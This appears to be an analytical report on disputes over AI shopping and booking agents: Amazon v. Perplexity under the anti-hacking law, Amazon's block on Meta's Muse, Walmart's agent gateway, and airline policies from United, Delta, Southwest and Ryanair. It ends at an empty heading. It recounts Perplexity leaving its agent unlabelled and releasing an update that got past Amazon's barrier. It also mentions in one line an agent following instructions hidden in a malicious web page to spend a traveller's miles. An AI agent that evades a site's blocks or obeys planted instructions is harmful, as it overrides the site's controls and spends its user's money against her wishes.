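DVSA bans booking agents that learners choose for themselves, and OpenTable bans any agent it hasn't approved. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on whether a customer's own agent needs the platform's permission. It concerns shopping, but an agent that books a table or a flight from inside its user's account raises the same legal question. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws, because the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's site. The ruling didn't require Amazon to allow any agent on its site, and less than seven weeks later Amazon blocked Meta's Muse.

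### How Comet shopped inside a customer's account

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer much as Chrome does. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can operate web pages. Suppose a customer signs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to order a kettle. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's guide to the case, sets out the steps:

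1. Comet fetches a page from Amazon and displays it on the customer's computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the customer asked for.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction, and Comet fetches the next page from Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket or has been ordered. Perplexity's servers choose each step, but only the customer's browser sends requests to Amazon's servers. The screenshots can include private information, because an Amazon account holds order history, delivery addresses and payment details.

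Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in Comet's user-agent string. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon maintained that a distinct label there would have let it block the Assistant. The risk of being blocked gave Perplexity a reason to omit the label. But without a label, Amazon would also have struggled to apply milder rules, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase an agent makes.

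SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its shop about a year before the lawsuit, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what happened next. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On October 31 its lawyer sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), which accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued on November 4.

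### The anti-hacking law

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. The CFAA forbids breaking into someone else's computer. It is easy to apply to a thief who guesses a password, but much harder to apply to a program that uses a password with the account holder's permission when the website's operator objects.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from a "protected computer". Amazon also had to show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)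 carries criminal penalties as well as allowing private lawsuits, so a broad reading in a shopping dispute could also make more people criminals.

Courts had dealt with similar disputes before AI agents existed. Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts in one place, had its users' permission to access their Facebook accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held the company liable. This was Amazon's best precedent, because Amazon had also told Perplexity to stay out.

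Courts later read the act more narrowly, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break the act by looking at it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

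### An injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to FindLaw, she found that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and Amazon.

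Perplexity appealed, and two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

In its written argument, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. Perplexity accused Amazon of seeking an "alarming expansion" of an act that Congress had meant for conduct like "breaking and entering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that at the June 11 hearing, one judge worried that upholding the injunction under a law passed decades before AI agents existed could have unintended consequences.

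### Who enters the website?

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. In the opinion, Judge Milan Smith first concluded that Perplexity itself doesn't communicate with Amazon's servers, because every request comes from the customer's browser.

Smith then decided that the customer, rather than Perplexity, enters Amazon's servers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but these actions "by themselves" don't amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant can't be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and that word refers to a person or a company. However advanced the Assistant is, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

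The court had to distinguish *Power Ventures*, an opinion it said dealt mostly with authorisation and only briefly with who was doing the accessing. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook, whereas Comet works through the customer's computer. The court also discussed a BrandTotal browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to its users. A lower court had found that the extension didn't access Meta's servers. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, so neither case fitted well.

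The court's reasoning is weakest where it moves from calling the Assistant a tool to calling it the customer's tool. Someone who uses a tool to enter a building is responsible for entering, but both the customer and Perplexity could be said to be using the Assistant. The customer sets the task, and Perplexity's servers determine where to click. Amazon argued that those servers aren't passive when they direct the Assistant inside a password-protected account. The court's answer makes most sense if Perplexity is like a friend on the phone who tells the customer which button to press, since nobody would accuse the friend of entering the shop. It makes less sense when Perplexity's software presses the buttons while the customer does something else.

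The court also had reason to favour Perplexity under the rule of lenity, by which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, its customers might have committed a crime by helping, and the court doubted that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

But the ruling also makes the customer's access the access that matters. Amazon probably couldn't accuse her of hacking while her account is open, since *Van Buren* suggests that someone who is entitled to enter doesn't become a hacker by entering in a way the owner dislikes. Her position would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and she sent the agent back under another name.

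Amazon also failed to show that it needed urgent protection. It had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product and would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court considered this harm abstract and thought that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for any poor results. The court also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

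California's law defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same result because that law also focuses on the person who gains or causes access.

### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

Amazon has a stronger case on policy than it had under the CFAA. A shop that can't recognise agents can't limit how often they search, trace a mistaken order to the software that placed it, or warn customers about an agent with a security flaw. It also has to deal with the customer when an agent buys the wrong thing. Perplexity could have reduced these problems by labelling its agent honestly, but instead released software that got past Amazon's barrier. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon wrote that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful.

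Amazon also argues that a business should be able to choose its intermediaries. It compares shopping agents with travel agencies that sell airline tickets and with food delivery apps, which it says should get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's menu under its own brand, while Comet acts for one person who already has an Amazon account. If that person asked her brother to sign in and order a kettle, few people would think he needed Amazon's permission. Unlike Comet, though, he wouldn't be doing this for millions of people at once or sending pictures of their accounts to a company's servers.

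Perplexity's main argument is that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may browse, compare and buy may use software to do so. In response to the security concern, Perplexity said Comet stores login details on the user's own computer, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. This protects passwords but doesn't stop private information from appearing in screenshots.

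Perplexity also suggested that Amazon was less worried about security than about customers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed. SiliconANGLE estimated in 2025 that tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue could be at stake, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own assistants to promote, and in May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). These interests are a good reason not to let Amazon alone judge which agents are safe, though they don't prove that the security concerns are false.

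Three civil liberties groups supported Perplexity for reasons that went beyond shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. After the ruling, EFF called it the right conclusion "as both a legal and technical matter", because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the CFAA, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Journalists and researchers often use automated tools to study websites against the owners' wishes. If an owner's objection were enough to turn such a visit into hacking, companies could use the CFAA to avoid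 scrutiny.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman argues that if every website could enforce its preferences about software, people would have to check for permission before doing ordinary things online. But he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. He expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

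### What the ruling left open

The August decision was about a temporary order, so it wasn't a final judgment even on the claims it discussed. Smith also wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

| What Amazon could try | Where the August ruling left it |
|---|---|
| Suing Perplexity under the CFAA or California's equivalent | Unlikely to succeed on the facts before the court |
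| Enforcing its terms of service against customers | Still possible, as a footnote confirms |
| Suing Perplexity for trespass, or for inducing customers to break their contracts | Not decided |
| Suing under the copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections | Not decided |
| Blocking the agent by technical means | Not restricted |

The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. If a later court found that Perplexity did access Amazon's servers, Amazon would still have to prove both.

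A court could rule differently on more autonomous agents. The Assistant depends on a user's direction, but an agent told once to keep a household supplied with coffee might choose the brand, price and date of every purchase for a year. The more the company's software decides, the harder it is to describe the customer as the person accessing Amazon each time. Cooley notes that greater control by the AI company could support a finding that the company itself gained access.

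The location of the browser matters too. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but Muse and the original Operator used browsers on their makers' servers. When Muse visits a shop, Meta's computers contact the shop directly. Meta could still argue that the customer is using Muse as a tool, but not that the browser runs on the customer's computer, which was the fact that helped Perplexity most. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. Following this advice may make an agent harder for websites to recognise, because its traffic comes from a customer's home.

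Goldman also raises a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. If the user is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster's complaint should have been against the brokers alone. Goldman suggests the cases could be reconciled if Amazon wins on other legal grounds. Alternatively, courts might treat a software company as the real actor once it helps its users enough, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

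The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives some protection to developers of booking agents that run in the customer's own browser. If a diner used one on OpenTable, the developer probably wouldn't be liable for hacking under the court's reasoning, but OpenTable could still close her account for breaking its terms. Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow the ruling, which was the first by a federal appeals court on the question. Airlines for America, the trade group for US airlines, filed a brief in the case, so the travel industry evidently saw that the outcome might affect it.

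On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

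Amazon returned to the lower court with an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit and says that server evidence contradicts what the company told the judges. The August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so proof that they did would seriously weaken it. The new complaint also relies more on contract law, which is how LinkedIn won after losing its hacking argument. The case against Perplexity doesn't seem to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026.

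### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon acted against Meta without waiting for that judgment. Muse had become one of the most popular new apps of the autumn, and CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported that it was at the top of the App Store. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday, September 20, Amazon began blocking the agent. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

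That wording fits the August ruling closely. The court had decided that the customer enters Amazon's site and that Amazon may regulate her through its terms of service. In the message, Amazon reminded customers of their contract with it and didn't accuse them or Meta of hacking.

According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleged that Muse scraped account data and ignored the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta's launch announcement had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. If that is true, Muse can't read or reveal a password, but the password is still stored on a system that neither the customer nor Amazon controls.

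The complaint about personal recommendations is much weaker than the others. A customer who sends an agent to buy a particular kettle may be glad to avoid Amazon's suggestions, and skipping them harms Amazon more clearly than it harms her.

Critics could also question whether Amazon follows its own principle. Its Buy For Me feature lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app, and James (2026), in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*, writes that Amazon has experience with an opt-out approach, in which a shop takes part unless it objects. But Amazon did object to Muse, so even an opt-out rule would have required Meta to respect its refusal, unless customers had a right to use an agent regardless of the shop's wishes. No US court has recognised such a right, in the August ruling or elsewhere.

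Technical blocking is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. In the nine months between Amazon's complaint against Perplexity and the August ruling, no court order kept Comet out, whereas Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in a weekend. Muse may have been easier to recognise because it browses from Meta's cloud. A block of this kind also lasts only as long as the other company chooses not to get round it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

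### The retailers that let Muse in

Meta has had more success with Amazon's competitors, and has agreements in the United States with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Muse launched in Britain in November 2026 with eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer and JD Sports, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). A retailer with a smaller share of online shopping than Amazon has more to gain from an assistant that brings in new customers, and less to lose if customers stop browsing its own pages.

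Walmart has published the most detailed arrangement. On October 21 it announced an Agent Gateway through which outside agents can shop, Agent Profiles for customers, and new terms for AI agents (Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026)). Customers can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a spending limit, and Walmart keeps the agent's purchases separate from the customer's personal orders (The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026)). Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

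The profiles address several of Amazon's objections without banning anyone. Walmart knows which purchases an agent made, and the customer decides in advance how much the agent can spend. Walmart told EconoTimes that its website can be slow and error-prone for automated programs (*Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls*, 2026), so the gateway should also work better than the website. The gateway started as a beta test for companies and developers. If small developers can join on the same terms as Meta, it will be much fairer than a set of private deals.

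But an agent that uses the gateway depends on Walmart for its information. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) notes that Muse has no access to a customer's Walmart shopping history. This protects the customer's privacy, but Muse can't look up which coffee she bought last time. Manic's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026) points out that Walmart also decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how the products are ranked.

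Suppose Walmart sells 200 kettles but shows Muse only 20. Muse might compare those 20 perfectly and still miss the best one for its user. Walmart also ranks the results on its own website, and most people never look at all 200 kettles, but someone shopping without an agent can keep scrolling or change the filters. An approved agent can therefore be more reliable than an unapproved one and still give its user fewer choices than she would have on her own.

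Muse gives its users more reach, and probably more reliability, than agents Walmart doesn't admit. Its users mostly save time over people who shop by hand, but they might also have an advantage in a Black Friday offer with only a few hundred items in stock. ChatGPT's restaurant bookings are slow partly because the diner has to confirm each one. Walmart's spending limit removes that step, so an agent with permission to buy a television for under $300 could order it while its owner was asleep. Whether it would beat a person to the last one depends on how often the gateway lets agents check for stock, and on whether Walmart keeps competing agents off its website.

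## Airlines that ban, build or approve booking agents

On November 11, 2026, about seven weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, United Airlines banned passengers from using AI agents to book or change its flights. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, calls this the first such move by a US airline. United cites account security, unintended purchases and a safety declaration at check-in. These reasons support narrower rules than the one United adopted, and its interest in selling directly to passengers better explains the rest of the ban.

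Delta has built its own assistant, and Southwest lets ChatGPT users search its flights. Ryanair began approving some online travel agencies in 2024 while obstructing others, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €256 million in December 2025.

### What United's contract forbids

United Airlines has added a ban on AI agents to its contract of carriage, the agreement a passenger accepts by buying a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new passages, which prohibit using AI agents "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any product or service. The ban also covers checking passengers in and changing their accounts, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026).

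United defines an AI agent broadly, as any software or service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously to search for, book, buy or manage anything United offers, including AI assistants and AI-enabled browsers. Such software counts as an agent "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions".

Suppose a browser agent finds a traveller a morning flight from Chicago to Denver and fills in her name. If she tells it to buy the ticket, she breaks the contract, even if she has checked the date and price first. The ban therefore applies to agents that ask before buying, such as Operator, as well as those that spend money unprompted.

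The definition mentions searching, but the forbidden acts that Schlappig quotes don't include it. Read alone, those acts seem to leave an agent free to watch fares and alert its owner, as long as the owner makes the booking. Schlappig warns that the wording could still affect tools that look for award seats, which passengers buy with miles.

United's website terms are stricter about searching. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that search engines may index the airline's public pages but AI agents need written permission. The terms also bar AI grounding, which means using information from United's pages to support an AI system's answers. United therefore accepts search results that send people to its website but objects to an assistant that reads the page and answers the question itself. Google's search engine now does both, so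 the distinction may be hard to apply.

The penalty can be more severe than losing an OpenTable account, which still leaves a diner free to phone another restaurant. United may cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent made or modified, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). If so, a passenger who booked by hand and later let an agent change her flight could lose the whole trip. Even with a full refund, she would have to buy another ticket at that day's price, which might be several times the original fare.

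She would also have little chance of winning in court. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 blocks most claims against airlines under state consumer law. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own contract, but United's contract allows it to cancel. She could complain to the Department of Transportation (DOT), which polices unfair practices by airlines.

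### Bookings through travel agencies

Amazon's block on Muse applies to Amazon's own shop, but United's policy extends to other companies' booking channels. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), United promises to restrict agents directly on its own website and app and "indirectly via travel agencies and aggregators".

United has considerable power over those companies. Airlines decide which agencies may issue their tickets and on what terms, and they already bill agencies that break fare or booking rules. If an assistant booked a United flight through an online agency, United could demand that the agency stop accepting such bookings. The agency would then have to detect bookings made by assistants or risk losing the right to sell United's flights.

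This could matter a lot to AI companies, because an agency offers flights from hundreds of airlines through one connection. Cross reports that OpenAI is in talks with Expedia and Booking.com about adding AI to their booking processes, though no named source has confirmed the details. An assistant that gets United's flights only through such an agency would lose them, even though it had never visited United's website.

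Enforcement will be uneven, especially against agents that run in the passenger's own browser, and the threat of cancelled tickets gives developers and passengers a reason to conceal their use of agents. United could also mistake a fast typist for an agent and cancel her ticket. She might have trouble proving that she booked it herself, since even an agent's approved purchase leaves much the same record as hers.

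### Passwords, mistakes and baggage

United's strongest reason for restricting agents is account security. A traveller who gives an agent her login details exposes her itineraries, her saved payment cards and her balance in MileagePlus, United's loyalty programme. Even if nobody steals her password, the agent might follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page and spend her miles. Federal law limits what a customer owes after credit card fraud but gives miles no comparable protection, so the airline or its customer bears the loss.

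This supports a ban on sharing passwords, and perhaps on letting agents into MileagePlus accounts at all. It doesn't support a ban on all bookings by agents, because people can buy a United ticket as a guest. The agent would still need the passenger's name, date of birth and payment details. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) emphasises this exposure of personal data. But travellers give the same information to the online travel agencies that sell United tickets.

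An airline can also give agents limited access without a password. United Airlines could set limits in advance, as Walmart does with its Agent Profiles. For example, a login could let an agent see flights and buy one ticket but not access miles or saved cards. Building that takes time, which is a reasonable argument for a temporary ban. United says in its statement that it will keep evaluating how personal assistants interact with its services, but it sets no date for a review.

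United's second reason is that agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts by mistake or use miles that the customer wanted to keep. Restaurants have already complained about AI bookings for the wrong number of people, and a mistaken flight booking costs much more. An agent looking for the lowest fare might also choose a ticket that doesn't include a cabin bag, and United's gate staff would then have to explain this to the customer.

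However, the contract also bans supervised agents. A passenger who reads the date, price and conditions before approving a booking has a fair chance to catch the agent's mistakes. United can't know whether she read them, and people do approve things without reading, but people who book by hand also skip the conditions and pick the wrong month.

Federal rules already make many of these mistakes reversible. When someone books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. A mistake may not be reversible if the flight leaves tomorrow, so United could reasonably require a person to confirm last-minute purchases.

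The third reason is safety. At check-in, passengers have to confirm that their bags don't contain banned substances such as explosives, and United warns that an automated answer could violate federal aviation rules. An agent that hasn't seen the suitcase can't know whether it contains spare lithium batteries. The question is also meant to make passengers think about what they packed, which doesn't happen if software answers for them.

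This is a good reason to stop agents from completing the declaration. The agent could still choose a seat, enter a passport number and then hand over to the passenger for the declaration, as some agents already do for payment. Cross calls the declaration a legal limit on agents, which is fair, but the rest of check-in doesn't raise the same problem.

United could extend the argument to booking, because airlines must also show passengers the baggage restrictions when they buy a ticket, and online buyers normally have to acknowledge them. But people often buy tickets for children, colleagues and elderly parents whose bags they will never see. Requiring the agent to pause at this point and show the passenger the notice would meet the concern while still letting it find the flight and fill in the form.

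The ban may be hardest on passengers who have trouble using websites. A traveller with poor sight might ask an AI-enabled browser to read the page aloud and fill in the form as she directs. Federal rules require airlines to make their websites accessible, but the contract's definition appears to cover her browser even if she supervises it closely.

### Who sells the ticket

A different motive fits the breadth of the ban better. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want AI agents to become a new layer of distribution between the airline and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago. Cross paraphrases Kirby, so the emphasis may not be his. But Aviation Week's *AI* reports that a senior United executive holds a similar view and believes AI's effect on airline retailing depends on who ultimately controls it.

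JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, also warned of new distribution costs and said he understood United's decision, according to airliners.de's *United schränkt Zugang für KI-Agenten ein, Jetblue fürchtet Kosten durch Vermittler*. An assistant that millions of people use to choose flights could eventually charge airlines for each booking or for a better place in its answers. Airlines have paid travel agencies and reservation systems for decades, so they have good reason to expect similar charges from AI assistants.

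Control also affects what United can sell along with the flight. Suppose a traveller finds a $200 fare on United's website. Before she pays, United can offer her a seat with more legroom for $60, a checked bag for $40 and a credit card that earns miles. An agent told to buy the cheapest ticket would decline all three. United's loyalty programme, MileagePlus, depends on such contact with customers. United valued the programme at about $22 billion when it borrowed against it in 2020.

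Skipping these offers harms the company more clearly than the customer, as with Amazon's recommendations. But some passengers would like the extra legroom, and a good agent could ask whether they want it.

The statement doesn't mention these commercial interests, but they help explain United's decision to pursue agents through travel agencies, where the security argument is weakest. An agent that buys a United ticket from an online agency doesn't need a MileagePlus password. United still has some concern about mistakes there, since a passenger with the wrong ticket may ask the airline to fix it, but human customers of those agencies make mistakes too.

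Kirby also complains about the cost of searches, according to Cross. An airline has to calculate prices and check seats for every search, even if nobody buys. If a person makes ten searches to buy a ticket and an agent makes 1,000, United spends 100 times as much on searches for the same sale. The complaint about searches is legitimate, but under a ban on booking, the airline still pays for any searches it fails to block, and the agent can't make the purchase that would help cover them.

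| Reason | A narrower rule that would address it |
|---|---|
| Agents can expose passwords and miles | No shared passwords, and a limited login for agents |
| Agents can buy the wrong thing | Passenger confirms each purchase |
| Software can't vouch for a suitcase | Passenger completes the baggage declaration |
| Automated searches cost money | A limit on searches, or a charge above it |
| Agents come between United and its customers | None, if United wants every sale to be direct |

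Only the last reason justifies banning agents from booking even when the passenger approves every step. A business is generally entitled to prefer direct sales, and Ryanair used to argue openly that selling direct kept its fares down. United's policy would be easier to judge if United made the same argument. Instead, United compares itself with banks and retailers that have restricted agents, and Cross names JPMorgan Chase and Amazon.

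The word "unauthorized" in United's statement also allows for approved agents. United could later approve one company's assistant in return for a low fee, its customers' contact details and a promise to show the legroom offer. A passenger whose agent was equally careful but had no contract would still risk losing her ticket. United doesn't appear to have announced such a partner by early December 2026.

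### Delta's assistant and Southwest's plugin

Delta has said that it has no partnership that lets outside agents such as ChatGPT or Muse book directly on its platforms. Those agents therefore lack Delta's approval, but this doesn't establish that Delta blocks all outside agents or would cancel a ticket one had bought. The evidence for a formal ban is weaker than Cross suggests in describing Delta as keeping outside agents locked out. If Vasile is right that United was the first US airline to announce a ban, Delta had not announced one before November 11.

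Delta has its own assistant, Delta Concierge. Delta Air Lines' *More control, fewer taps* announced that the assistant was available in the airline's app to every member of its SkyMiles loyalty programme, less than a year after testing began. It helps with disruptions, cancellations and bag tracking, and uses what Delta knows about the customer's trips. By August 2026 it could cancel an eligible flight during a conversation and then request a refund or issue a credit, according to Future Travel Experience's *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (2026). Cross adds that it can complete new bookings and changes once the customer signs in.

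An airline's own assistant lets customers book without sharing a password with another company, and it should know the airline's rules better than a general-purpose agent does. But Delta, for example, has no reason to build an assistant that recommends a cheaper flight on Southwest. Travelers who want to compare airlines need an assistant that works for them, or have to do it by hand.

Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin in October 2026. *Southwest Airlines launches ChatGPT plugin to help travellers discover and shop* (Falconer, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind from a US airline. Users can browse Southwest's flights inside ChatGPT and follow a link to the airline's website, so Southwest keeps the sale, the customer's details and the chance to offer extras. This arrangement resembles Google's restaurant search more than ChatGPT's restaurant bookings.

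Southwest and United have taken opposite approaches to ChatGPT, as Cross says, but Southwest is less open than that contrast suggests. For years it kept its fares off most comparison sites. In 2021 a Texas court ordered Kiwi.com, an online travel agency, to stop selling Southwest's tickets without permission. Southwest began listing fares on Google Flights in 2024 and selling through Expedia in 2025. The plugin continues this practice of choosing partners one at a time and doesn't give other companies' agents permission to book.

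The plugin lets ChatGPT users search Southwest's flights with the airline's approval. People who book by hand can search Southwest's website, and there is no public evidence that the plugin offers lower fares or seats that the website doesn't show. The plugin is mainly a convenience for people who already plan trips in ChatGPT.

### Twelve seats after a cancelled flight

Most flights have empty seats until shortly before departure, so travelers compete less for ordinary tickets than diners do for tables at popular restaurants. The exceptions are cheap fares, award seats and the next flight out after a cancellation. An airline may sell only a few seats at its lowest price, and an agent that checks constantly is more likely to get one. Under United's policy, that agent would need written permission to use the website, and its owner would have to make the booking.

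Cancellations create a sharper conflict. Suppose a storm strands 150 passengers and the next flight has 12 empty seats. If the seats go to whoever asks first and everyone is equally quick, each passenger has an 8% chance of getting one. If 30 of them have an assistant that rebooks within seconds, all 12 seats go to people in that group, so each of the 30 has a 40% chance and the other 120 passengers have none.

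If an airline allows only its own assistant to rebook passengers, the airline decides who those 30 people are. Delta Concierge already helps passengers rebook during disruptions, but no public evidence shows that it gets seats before people using the rest of the app. United promotes its app for rescheduling in bad weather but forbids passengers' own agents to change their tickets. Passengers can use either airline's app themselves, so an assistant's speed matters only if it acts without waiting for them.

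Airlines don't have to reward speed when they rebook passengers. They can rebook people automatically, and often favour frequent flyers when they do. An airline could also give priority to people who would otherwise miss a connection, or collect requests for ten minutes and draw lots. Neither method favours the fastest assistant, so the airline wouldn't need to ban outside agents to make rebooking fair.

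### Ryanair's approved agencies

Ryanair, an Irish low-cost airline, faced many of the same questions before AI agents existed. It sells mainly through its own website and app, but online travel agencies used software to read its fares and book flights for their customers, often without its agreement. This software did much the same job on Ryanair's website as a personal agent would, though it belonged to companies.

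Ryanair complained that some agencies added a hidden charge to the fare, or entered their own email address and payment card instead of the passenger's. When an agency entered its own details, Ryanair couldn't tell the passenger about a delay, and a refund could go to the agency. These harms are better documented than most of those United describes, and they affected passengers as well as the airline.

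In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a Dutch price-comparison site, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website owner can use a contract to restrict how others use its data, even when copyright and database rights don't protect that data. Ryanair could therefore rely on its terms of use, as Amazon could after the August ruling. Ryanair also required many customers of unapproved agencies to verify their identity, which could involve facial recognition, before they could check in online.

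In December 2023, several large agencies, including Booking.com, Kiwi.com and Kayak, suddenly stopped selling Ryanair's flights. The airline expected this to reduce the share of seats it filled that December and January by one or two percentage points. Ryanair evidently didn't need the agencies very much, since its planes were still 91% full in December, compared with 92% a year earlier. War in the Middle East had also disrupted its schedule, so the agencies' departure may not explain the whole difference.

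Ryanair then began approving agencies that accepted its conditions. Loveholidays signed the first agreement in January 2024, and Kiwi.com, TUI and On the Beach soon followed. Approved agencies promised to show Ryanair's prices without hidden mark-ups and to pass on passengers' real contact details. In return, they got authorised access to Ryanair's flights, and their customers avoided the extra identity check. Ryanair called agencies without its approval "pirates".

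This arrangement favored customers of approved agencies over customers of other agencies. Two people could book the same flight through different agencies, and only the one whose agency lacked a contract would have to scan her face. The approved agency's customer was no better off than someone who booked directly with Ryanair, and may have been slightly worse off if the agency's contract limited how it could combine the flight with a hotel or another airline's ticket.

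Ryanair also sued Booking.com under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. It argued that Booking.com had used other companies to get into the part of Ryanair's website that requires a login. In July 2024 a Delaware jury agreed and put Ryanair's loss at $5,000, the minimum the law requires. Judge William Bryson overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved that much loss. Ryanair said it would appeal.

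The case shows how poorly the law's definition of loss fits an airline's real concern. Ryanair may have cared much more about who controlled the sale than about a few thousand dollars of technical costs. An anti-hacking law wasn't meant to measure damage such as losing a customer relationship or the chance to sell that customer a hotel room.

### The Italian fine

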